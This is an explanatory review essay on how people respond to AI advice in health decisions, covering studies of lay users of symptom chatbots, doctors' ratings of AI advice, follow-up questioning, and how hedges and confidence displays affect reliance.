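People can reach the same decision in different ways, and response times can reveal some of the difference. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed people X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet, each with a verdict of "fractured" or "not fractured". Participants pressed a key to agree or disagree, under pressure to be quick. They were online workers with no required medical background, 46 in each of two experiments, so the results show how people respond to advice labelled with its source, not how doctors in particular do.

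In the first experiment, the verdict came from an AI or from other participants, and people took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. In the second, the human verdicts supposedly came from trained radiologists, and the difference was 47 milliseconds. People agreed with the AI about as often as with the humans. The one clear exception was in the second experiment, where they accepted correct verdicts of "not fractured" 92% of the time when they came from radiologists and 88% when they came from the AI.

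A delay could arise in several ways, and the researchers used a mathematical model of decisions to separate them. The model treats a decision as a race. Evidence for "agree" and for "disagree" builds up over time, and whichever first reaches its threshold wins. Three things can then differ between advisers:

- **The rate at which evidence builds up.** If people found the X-ray harder to judge with an AI's verdict above it, evidence would build more slowly.
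- **The starting point.** If people were set against the AI from the outset, "disagree" would have a head start.
- **The threshold.** If people wanted to be surer before answering, both options would have further to go.

A difference in the threshold fitted the data best. People seemed to want more evidence before accepting or rejecting an AI's verdict than a human's, which is caution rather than prejudice against AI. The support is fairly strong in the first experiment but mixed in the second, where one of the four threshold comparisons leaned the other way. Van Maanen and colleagues call the effect small, and a general readiness to agree with advice from either source was between 5 and 30 times larger.

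If doctors react in the same way, Gaube's results are less puzzling. A doctor could be warier of an AI, look at its suggestion a little longer and then accept it anyway. More caution should reduce mistakes, but there was little sign of that here, perhaps because an extra twentieth or tenth of a second is too short for much checking.

### Why doctors mark advice down and follow it anyway

In Gaube's study, radiologists rated AI advice lower but were no less likely to follow it. In Vinas's first experiment, doctors rated how reliable the AI's classification was, but their ratings didn't predict how differently they treated the two groups of patients.

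Part of the explanation is that a rating can drop by half a point, but a diagnosis changes only if the doctor's confidence crosses a threshold. Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure of a collapsed lung when a colleague suggests it and 70% sure when an AI does (both figures are invented). The radiologist would rate the AI's advice lower but diagnose a collapsed lung both times. Only doctors who were already nearly undecided would change their diagnosis. Ratings also capture smaller differences than a count of right and wrong diagnoses over eight cases, so the same experiment can detect a small change in opinion and miss a small change in behaviour. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions.

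The advice may also influence doctors before they think about who gave it. A suggestion can change what people see, as with the mole that GPT-4V called asymmetrical, and rating the adviser lower afterwards doesn't undo that. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after first looking at a case themselves, whereas software can show them its answer before they have looked.

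Doctors may also have social reasons for what they say about AI. Medical Economics (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 276 clinicians rated a doctor's clinical skill and competence lower if the doctor appeared to rely on generative AI for a treatment decision. The penalty was smaller when the doctor used AI only to check a decision. Doctors who expect this reaction from colleagues could protect their reputation by giving an AI's advice a low rating, even if they quietly use it. Nobody has shown that this happened in Gaube's experiment, although the researchers list the wish to give an acceptable answer as a possible explanation.

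The doubts were at least partly real, however. Physicians in that experiment were less confident in wrong diagnoses than in correct ones, and those who rated the advice lower tended to be less confident too. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong, but the task only let them pick a diagnosis. In a hospital, a doctor with the same doubt could order a CT scan or ask a radiologist to take a look.

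## Members of the public using a chatbot to decide what to do about symptoms

In most of the experiments so far, someone other than the participant had already asked the question. Someone who feels ill at home has to write it themselves, and what they include limits how good the advice can be. They then have to decide what to do with the reply.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) studied both steps in one randomised experiment.

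### Ten scenarios and five courses of action

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Each described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included details unrelated to the illness so that participants had to work out what mattered.

Participants then chose which healthcare service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The three doctors had agreed on the best option for each scenario. Participants also had to explain their choice and name every medical condition they considered relevant. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of them.

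A total of 1,298 UK adults took part between August and October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering), or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each person completed one or two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

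None of the chatbot groups differed detectably from the control group in choosing the right course of action. Overall, participants chose correctly in 43% of responses, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The chatbot groups named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses, compared with more than 40% for the control group, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

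### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models, which shows how much the models could have contributed. The table shows the relevant medical conditions at each stage, from the models' direct answers to the participants' answers.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
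| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell 26 points, from 94.9% to 68.6%, when a person described the symptoms. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer. The second drop was larger, although the first gets more attention. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, yet its users named the fewest.

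Part of the first loss arose because the researchers told the models to list the relevant conditions, whereas participants asked whatever they liked. Some participants asked only closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

### What users left out

Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or in response to a question from the model, and the other nine never did.

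One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, a reasonable guess from that description, but a doctor would have asked where the pain was.

The model also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, it first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, its response focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia".

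The best-known example involves two people given the same scenario, in which a 20-year-old student gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes the messages both people sent to GPT-4o. The first person reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids and over-the-counter painkillers. It also advised seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

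The second person described the same stiff neck and trouble with light, but wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room or call emergency services, because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

Bean told the newspaper that very small words make very big differences, but "suddenly" is important medical information, because a severe headache that starts abruptly is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. The first message lacked that information, so some difference between the replies was justified. GPT-4o was still wrong to reassure the first person. A terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is worrying however it began, and one question about when it started would have revealed the missing fact. The two exchanges also can't show how much of the difference came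 from the wording, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same message.

Neither person could have known that the other would get the opposite advice. Following GPT-4o's advice would have been riskier than ignoring it for the first person and safer for the second.

### What users failed to take up

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. The share would have stayed at about 34% if participants had picked from the model's suggestions at random, and would have been close to 100% whenever the model had offered a good suggestion if they had been able to tell good ones from bad. The gain of under five percentage points is probably real but very small.

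This also helps explain the size of the second loss. Participants named about 60% as many conditions as the model had mentioned. If they had kept 60% of its suggestions at random, they would have ended up with a relevant one in roughly 41 of every 100 cases, down from 68.6 (assuming one relevant suggestion in each conversation that had any). Much of the loss could therefore have come from people shortening a list without knowing which conditions to keep.

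In at least half of the conversations where the model named a relevant condition, the participant's answer didn't include one, which is underreliance by the usual definition. But more than 60% of the conditions participants named were wrong, and many of those presumably came from the model too. Participants were rejecting right suggestions and accepting wrong ones, so raising or lowering their overall trust in the chatbot would have fixed only one of the two mistakes.

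Participants who left out a condition hadn't necessarily rejected it, though. Someone who had decided to go to hospital may have written down only the first reason that came to mind.

Participants' explanations for their choices suggest that some had little basis for them. Two treated the model like a person, one of them noting that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some symptoms, then used them to test the model's suggestions. A Llama 3 user with the kidney stone scenario noticed that the model had misread the symptoms and steered the conversation to the right conclusion. So lay people can sometimes catch a chatbot's mistakes, at least when these involve something they know, such as what they just told it.

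Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had been no better at choosing what to do and worse at identifying the conditions.

### Keeping the final decision

An earlier German trial removed the first of the two losses, because the researchers entered the symptoms into the tools themselves and participants couldn't leave anything out. In *Technology-Supported Self-Triage Decision Making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 600 people read a description of symptoms that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and looking after the problem themselves, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again.

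| | Right before advice | Right after advice | Kept their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% | 73% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% | 83% |

ChatGPT wasn't useful even with complete information. Most people stuck with their first choice, and those who changed it after reading ChatGPT's advice mostly moved towards more urgent care, which made them worse at recognising problems they could treat at home. Ada's users got better at recognising these problems. We can't tell from the trial whether Ada gave better advice or presented it more usefully, because the two systems differed in both.

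The preprint breaks down how often people followed right and wrong advice, but the counts can't be correct. They include 170 people in the Ada group who started out wrong and received right advice, though only about 141 people in that group started out wrong. For ChatGPT, the preprint gives 38 out of 52 as 57%, when it is 73%. The before-and-after figures in the table don't depend on this breakdown and are safer to use.

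Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people, mostly friends, relatives and acquaintances, who thought aloud while using one of the two systems. They used it to gather information and narrow down the possibilities, but made the final decision themselves. They usually compared the advice with their own experience. One accepted ChatGPT's self-care tips because similar things had worked before. Another, who had felt sure the problem wasn't urgent, was confused when ChatGPT began with the worst diagnoses. People who felt overwhelmed by the possibilities tended to settle on seeing a doctor quickly. Some also dismissed advice because it was generic. One had already described the symptoms, and complained that ChatGPT recommended an appointment if they were new or worsening.

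When people have no better way to check advice, it is sensible to compare it with their own experience, and this works for ailments they have had before. It fails for the student in the cinema because he has had plenty of headaches but never a brain haemorrhage, so a suggestion of migraine fits his experience better than the correct diagnosis does.

### Would it happen with today's chatbots?

The models in the Oxford experiment are now two years old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company had retired the version used in the experiment and that newer ones answer health questions much better. The 34.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how well people do with current chatbots.

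Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't have changed much, however. When given the full scenario, the models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so a perfect model could have added only about five percentage points at that stage. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, similarly told Science News, "The problem was interaction with people". A newer model could still do better by handling vague descriptions, asking for missing details or making its main suggestion harder to overlook. Bean and colleagues leave open whether gains on medical tests will carry over to real users.

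Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford, objected that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented patient's. Real patients could do better or worse than the participants did. A person with gallstones already knows where it hurts, and is more likely to persist until the answer makes sense. But the participants worked from a description that doctors had written to contain every important fact. Real patients may not have noticed that their headache began suddenly, and they may be frightened, confused or in too much pain to type.

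Participants received £2.25 whether or not they answered correctly, so some may not have tried very hard. But the control group was paid the same way and still named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did. Low effort could explain that result only if it does more harm in a chat than in a web search. That is possible, since a chatbot has only the information the user types, whereas a web page lists symptoms that readers can compare with their own. In the German trial, a correct final answer earned a bonus of only €0.06, and ChatGPT users didn't improve there either.

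Because the control group could search the web, the experiment measured what a chatbot adds to the help people already have. It provides little evidence about people who would otherwise guess. Bean and colleagues' online summary of the study states that "people are better off not using chatbots", which is broader than the result. People using the three models tested did worse at naming conditions, but the experiment detected no difference in how well they decided where to go for help, which matters more to a patient. AI summaries were also still uncommon in search results in 2024, whereas a control group told to search as usual today would read a good deal of AI advice.

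People who know what to tell a model and can judge its reply do seem to benefit. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed cases of diseases such as lupus. Students with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The tasks differed too much from those in the Oxford experiment for a direct comparison, but the students had the two skills that the Oxford participants seemed to lack.

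### When the chatbot asks the questions

Doctors don't expect patients to know which facts matter, so they take a history by asking systematically about the symptoms and the patient's past. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that chatbot consultations lack this step. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor had already reached the final diagnosis for 66 after reading the referral letter and taking the history. Bean similarly told the *New York Times* that chatbots should ask follow-up questions so that users don't have to compose the perfect message.

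The largest test of this idea used real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version was Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, which behaved much like an ordinary chatbot and let users decide what to mention. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians checked 517 cases in which the user had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and counted the chatbot as right if any of its top five suggestions matched that diagnosis.

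All four interviewing versions, which instructed the model to keep asking questions, beat the ordinary chat, with accuracy about 28% higher on average. Versions based on the standard questions that medical students learn were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for versions in which the model chose its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the Oxford experiment, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with lay people, but at most 34.5% of users wrote one down afterwards. Breda and colleagues, who present their study as an answer to that experiment, wrongly describe it as showing that the AI's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 34.5% when lay people relayed the symptoms. An interview can recover some of the accuracy the AI loses when users relay the symptoms. But Breda's study didn't measure what users believed or did after seeing the five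 suggestions, so it can't show whether interviewing also makes them more likely to write down a relevant condition the AI has named. A list of five could even make that less likely, as users in Oxford struggled to choose from two or three.

People also have to notice a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) watched people discuss their own health questions with several prototype chatbots. When a prototype asked its questions first and waited several turns to answer, all ten participants replied to the questions, and eight preferred it to a prototype that answered immediately. When another prototype put its questions in or after a long answer, only one participant in ten replied to them directly. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical.

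The team then put the questions and the current best answer in separate columns, and compared this version with plain Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 130 participants found the version with questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which they would use next time. Sayres and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was more accurate.

Chatbots may be getting better at asking follow-up questions without special designs. According to figures OpenAI gave the *New York Times*, current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask one as the earlier version. But *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations that revealed the patient's details gradually, and when the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of cases, even with a short instruction about the task. They too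 often went straight to recommending care. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) found that models from several families took incomplete histories, most often by failing to ask about past illnesses.

Neither of those tests involved live users, and the Oxford experiment gives a reason to be cautious about such tests. Its researchers repeated the study with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than people did, and struggled with different scenarios. Tests without people can show that a model fails to ask a question, but not how a worried person would have answered it or interpreted the advice.

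Being asked questions also has a drawback. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or booking a trip. An AI assistant gave 180 people plans that they could accept or ask to change. Half the people first answered two questions about their preferences. Some plans contained a planted mistake that broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to install when the limit was one week.

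| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted plans without a mistake | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted plans with a mistake | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions accepted more good plans and more bad ones, and the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed (22 points without questions, 24 with them). Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their plans fitted the preferences they had just given, but they also checked less. They were more likely to accept a plan with a mistake when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%), as if being asked about that part meant it was correct.

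If the same acceptance rates held for health advice, people who answered questions first would make more correct decisions (accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice) as long as the advice was right more than about 46% of the time, even if the questions didn't improve it. In Breda's study the questions improved the advice considerably, so a chatbot that interviews its users would probably help most of them. It would harm those who get wrong advice after a careful interview, because a patient who has just told a chatbot where the pain is, when it began and what makes it worse has good reason to feel understood and is less likely to doubt the answer.

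## Answers that say how sure they are

Hedges in a chatbot's answers, such as "I'm not sure, but this could be a migraine", can help people see when to doubt its advice. They can also put people off good advice. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether the hedges appear in wrong answers or right ones.

### Hedges have to fall on the wrong answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, to people who can't judge the content and rely only on the wording. To illustrate, assume they follow 90% of the unhedged answers and 40% of the hedged ones. Each question has two possible answers, so people who reject a wrong answer make the correct decision.

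| Where the hedges fall | Right answers followed, out of 80 | Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| On every answer | 32 | 8 | 44 |
| On 20 right and 5 wrong answers, as if at random | 62 | 15.5 | 66.5 |
| On 10 right and 15 wrong answers | 67 | 10.5 | 76.5 |

In the first three rows, people follow four right answers for every wrong one, the same ratio as in the chatbot's answers. Hedging every answer leads people to follow 10 fewer wrong answers, but also 40 fewer right ones. Only in the last row do the hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

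A hedge therefore improves reliance only if it appears on a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The gap between how often people follow right and wrong answers is

(0.9 − 0.4) × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

In the last row that is 0.5 × (75% − 12.5%), or about 31 percentage points. In the other rows it is zero, as it would be for the same disclaimer attached to every answer.

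In this example, hedging increases the number of correct decisions only if it meets a stricter condition, that more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. This is because a hedge prevents half a mistake on average when the answer is wrong and causes half a mistake when it is right.

That gets harder as chatbots become more accurate. Suppose 95 of the 100 answers are right, and the hedges still fall on 75% of the wrong answers and 12.5% of the right ones. Then about 12 right answers and fewer than 4 wrong ones carry a hedge, and correct decisions drop from 86 without hedges to 82 with them. The hedges would still be worth having if following a wrong answer were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is more plausible for a blood clot than for dry skin. They would also be worth having if people responded to a hedge by ringing a pharmacist instead of discarding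 the answer.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful hedges either. A chatbot that attached "I'm 80% sure" to all 100 of the original answers would be perfectly calibrated, but the hedges wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the term "discrimination" for the missing ability to tell which answers are wrong, rather than how many.

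### How people read a hedge, or the lack of one

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that measured how particular phrases affect people's reliance on AI. Twenty-five people saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

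Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time after a confident phrase or a plain opening such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time after a doubtful phrase. A chatbot that rarely hedges therefore sounds certain about almost everything. Unless asked to express confidence or doubt, the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models that the researchers tested in 2023 did so in only 5% of their answers.

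Zhou, Hwang and colleagues trace the shortage of hedges to a stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. In four datasets of such comparisons, phrases expressing doubt appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. A model trained to predict these preferences scored plain openings at 4.03 on average and doubtful ones at −1.86, so training may have turned a slight human bias against doubt into a strong one.

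Further groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. When the AI expressed confidence only in right answers and doubt only in wrong ones, people made good choices 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the last 30 rounds, the AI's wording always matched whether it was right, but this group made good choices only 86% of the time. A group that instead saw five doubtful right answers early on recovered to 98%. Confident wrong answers seem to harm people's choices for longer than doubtful right ones, though the groups were small and the researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. People with health questions rarely get feedback this quickly, if they get any.

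The same phrase can also have different effects in different settings. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied less on "I believe it's" and similar phrases when the AI usually sounded very sure than when it usually sounded unsure. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made people rely slightly more on the words that followed.

Confidence can still be ambiguous when it is given as a number or label. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, about ways of displaying a chatbot's confidence in an answer about a medicine's side effects. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't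 need to.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Confidence labels and sources had a small effect on what people thought of an answer, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of answers to medical questions whatever the label, so labels tested on other subjects may have less effect on health questions.

### "I'm not sure, but" on medical questions

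In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of uncertainty in AI answers about medical facts. In September 2023 they asked 404 US adults eight difficult yes/no questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A". The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search chatbot, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four wrong.

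One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, which was personal in one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal in the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group saw no AI answers.

| | No hedges | Personal doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
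| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Said they used the AI's answer | 77.3% | 64.8% | 72.3% | n/a |
| Said they searched the internet themselves | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |

Compared with answers without hedges, answers that expressed personal doubt lowered agreement by about 6 points and raised accuracy by about 9, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The differences in which sources people used could also be due to chance. People without AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

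Kim and colleagues conclude that personal doubt works better, but the evidence is thin because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. People were less interested in using the system again after personal doubt (2.91 out of 5) than after impersonal doubt (3.36), so a company that wants people to come back has some reason to prefer the impersonal wording.

On individual answers, impersonal hedges seemed to lower agreement more than personal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. Among those who saw personal hedges, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be chance. One explanation for the smaller drop is that reading "I'm not sure" a few times made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers.

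The researchers' breakdown by right and wrong answers fits this. Because each question had only two options, their accuracy figures also give the share of people who followed the AI:

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Personal doubt group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Personal doubt group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
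| Impersonal doubt group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal doubt group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

People in the personal doubt group followed fewer wrong answers than the group without hedges, even when those answers sounded sure. (Kim and colleagues estimated these figures separately for each group and did not plan the analysis in advance, so comparisons between groups are rough.)

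The hedges were assigned to answers at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. By the condition above, they shouldn't have improved judgment. Yet the gap between how often people followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones was about 5 points wider with personal doubt than with no doubt, and about 3.5 points wider with impersonal doubt.

This is probably because people could check the answer. In the personal doubt group, 34.1% said they did their own internet search when the answer included a hedge, compared with 23.0% when it didn't. A search is more likely to change someone's mind when the AI is wrong than when it is right, so even a badly placed hedge can help someone who responds by searching. The condition applies strictly only to people who have no other information.

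Random hedges probably wouldn't help with a more accurate AI. When answers expressed personal doubt, accuracy was 8.4 points higher if the AI was wrong and 3.0 points lower if it was right. At those rates, hedging at random lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, or about 57% for impersonal doubt. These thresholds rest on eight questions and small differences, but it makes sense that random hedges would do more harm when a chatbot is right more often.

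The hedge also replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened each answer, so the lack of a blunt verdict may explain some of its effect. Most of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the system had failed to find or understand a good answer, but a few suspected other motives. One thought it hedged to "absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". More people might reasonably come to suspect this if chatbots hedged on everything.

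### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

A medical answer usually contains several claims, and a chatbot may have good grounds for most of them, so a hedge at the start doesn't show which one to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) tested whether marking uncertainty in more detail works better. They gave 192 US adults with degrees eight medical questions, adapted from the same collection Kim's team had used, with answers from GPT-4o mini. Again, four of the answers were right and four were wrong. All participants could follow links in the answers or use a search panel on the page.

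A quarter of the participants saw no indication of doubt. The others saw one of three displays:

- **Whole answer:** a bar with a single uncertainty score, which the model had given when asked.
- **Each reasoning step:** a diagram with the main claim in the middle and the arguments for and against it around it, each with its own score.
- **Each word:** red shading that was darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

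| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Marking individual words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by 5.9 points when the AI was right and 5.6 points when it was wrong, so the marking did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

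The paper doesn't establish why shading doubtful words increased agreement. Perhaps the unshaded text looked as if it had been verified. The shading is also a poor guide to truth, because a word can have a low probability when several others would fit equally well. If "often" and "usually" both fit, for example, the model splits its probability between them, and the sentence may be correct with either. Some participants said the shading guided them to parts that needed checking, but opinions of it were more divided than opinions of the other displays.

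The diagram of reasoning steps had a different effect. People who saw it clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when no doubt was shown, and searched the web for 24.7% compared with 34.2%. One participant didn't check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". (The direction of this result is safer than its size. Elsewhere the paper gives the same group's click rate as 11.8% on right answers and 20.4% on wrong ones, which can't average 31.8%.)

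Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without going elsewhere. If so, they judged it no better than people without the diagram, since both groups agreed with wrong answers almost equally. Unlike the other displays, the diagram also gave arguments for and against the answer, so its effect may have little to do with the scores. People who saw it checked less, even though they were the least confident in their own final answers (3.96 out of 5, against 4.25 among people shown no uncertainty).

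The result is hard to reconcile with Kim's, where doubt seemed to prompt people to search. The format may explain the difference. Kim's participants read a sentence that sounded like a person hesitating, whereas Villavicencio's saw scores and shading, which look like the results of a completed test. The search panel may also have encouraged everyone to check, leaving hedges less able to increase checking. Neither experiment compared words with graphics directly.

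The researchers wanted to reflect how models behave, so they did not select answers for the quality of their confidence scores. They suggest that overconfident scores on wrong answers may explain the lack of improvement. If so, the experiment was a fair test of the displays people might get at the time, but we can learn little from it about what accurate scores could do.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

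Confidence labels can be accurate only if they draw on information about which answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025) found that LLMs often contain this information but that their explanations don't convey it.

Its questions were mostly non-medical. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on ten subjects including physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. The researchers recorded each model's internal confidence, which for the multiple-choice questions was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. Without seeing this confidence, the 301 US participants read the question and the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

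The models' internal confidence and readers' confidence can be compared by how often each is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time on the multiple-choice questions and 78% on trivia, while readers' confidence was higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

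In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording, but it also rose with length. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest answers gave only the choice and how sure the model was. Readers of long explanations were more confident but no better at picking out right answers (54%, compared with 57% for the briefest). A long health answer can therefore seem more certain without helping a lay person judge it, and its length can weaken the effect of a short hedge at the start.

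Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They picked out the cases in which a participant happened to see an explanation with uncertain wording for a low-confidence answer or confident wording for a high-confidence one, rather than running a new experiment. In those cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the models' default explanations.

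Their decisions did not improve, however. Recognising a doubtful answer helps little if someone can only guess at a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants' own answers matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result from Zhang and colleagues, who found that knowing an AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also cites an experiment in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

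Someone with a health problem is often better placed than these participants, because they can turn to a pharmacist, a nurse line or a doctor when an answer is doubtful. "I'm not sure this is a pulled muscle" is useful to the man with the sore calf if someone else can examine his leg. If he has no one to ask, the same words may leave him more worried and no better informed.

### Whether models hedge in the right places

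A model's internal signals are moderately good at picking out errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reviews studies that used the same right-versus-wrong comparison and reports scores mostly between 70% and 85%, and at most 79% for GPT-4 on medical questions. The hedges in the last row of the worked example would score 81%, so the example assumed hedges about as accurate as these signals can support. But a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

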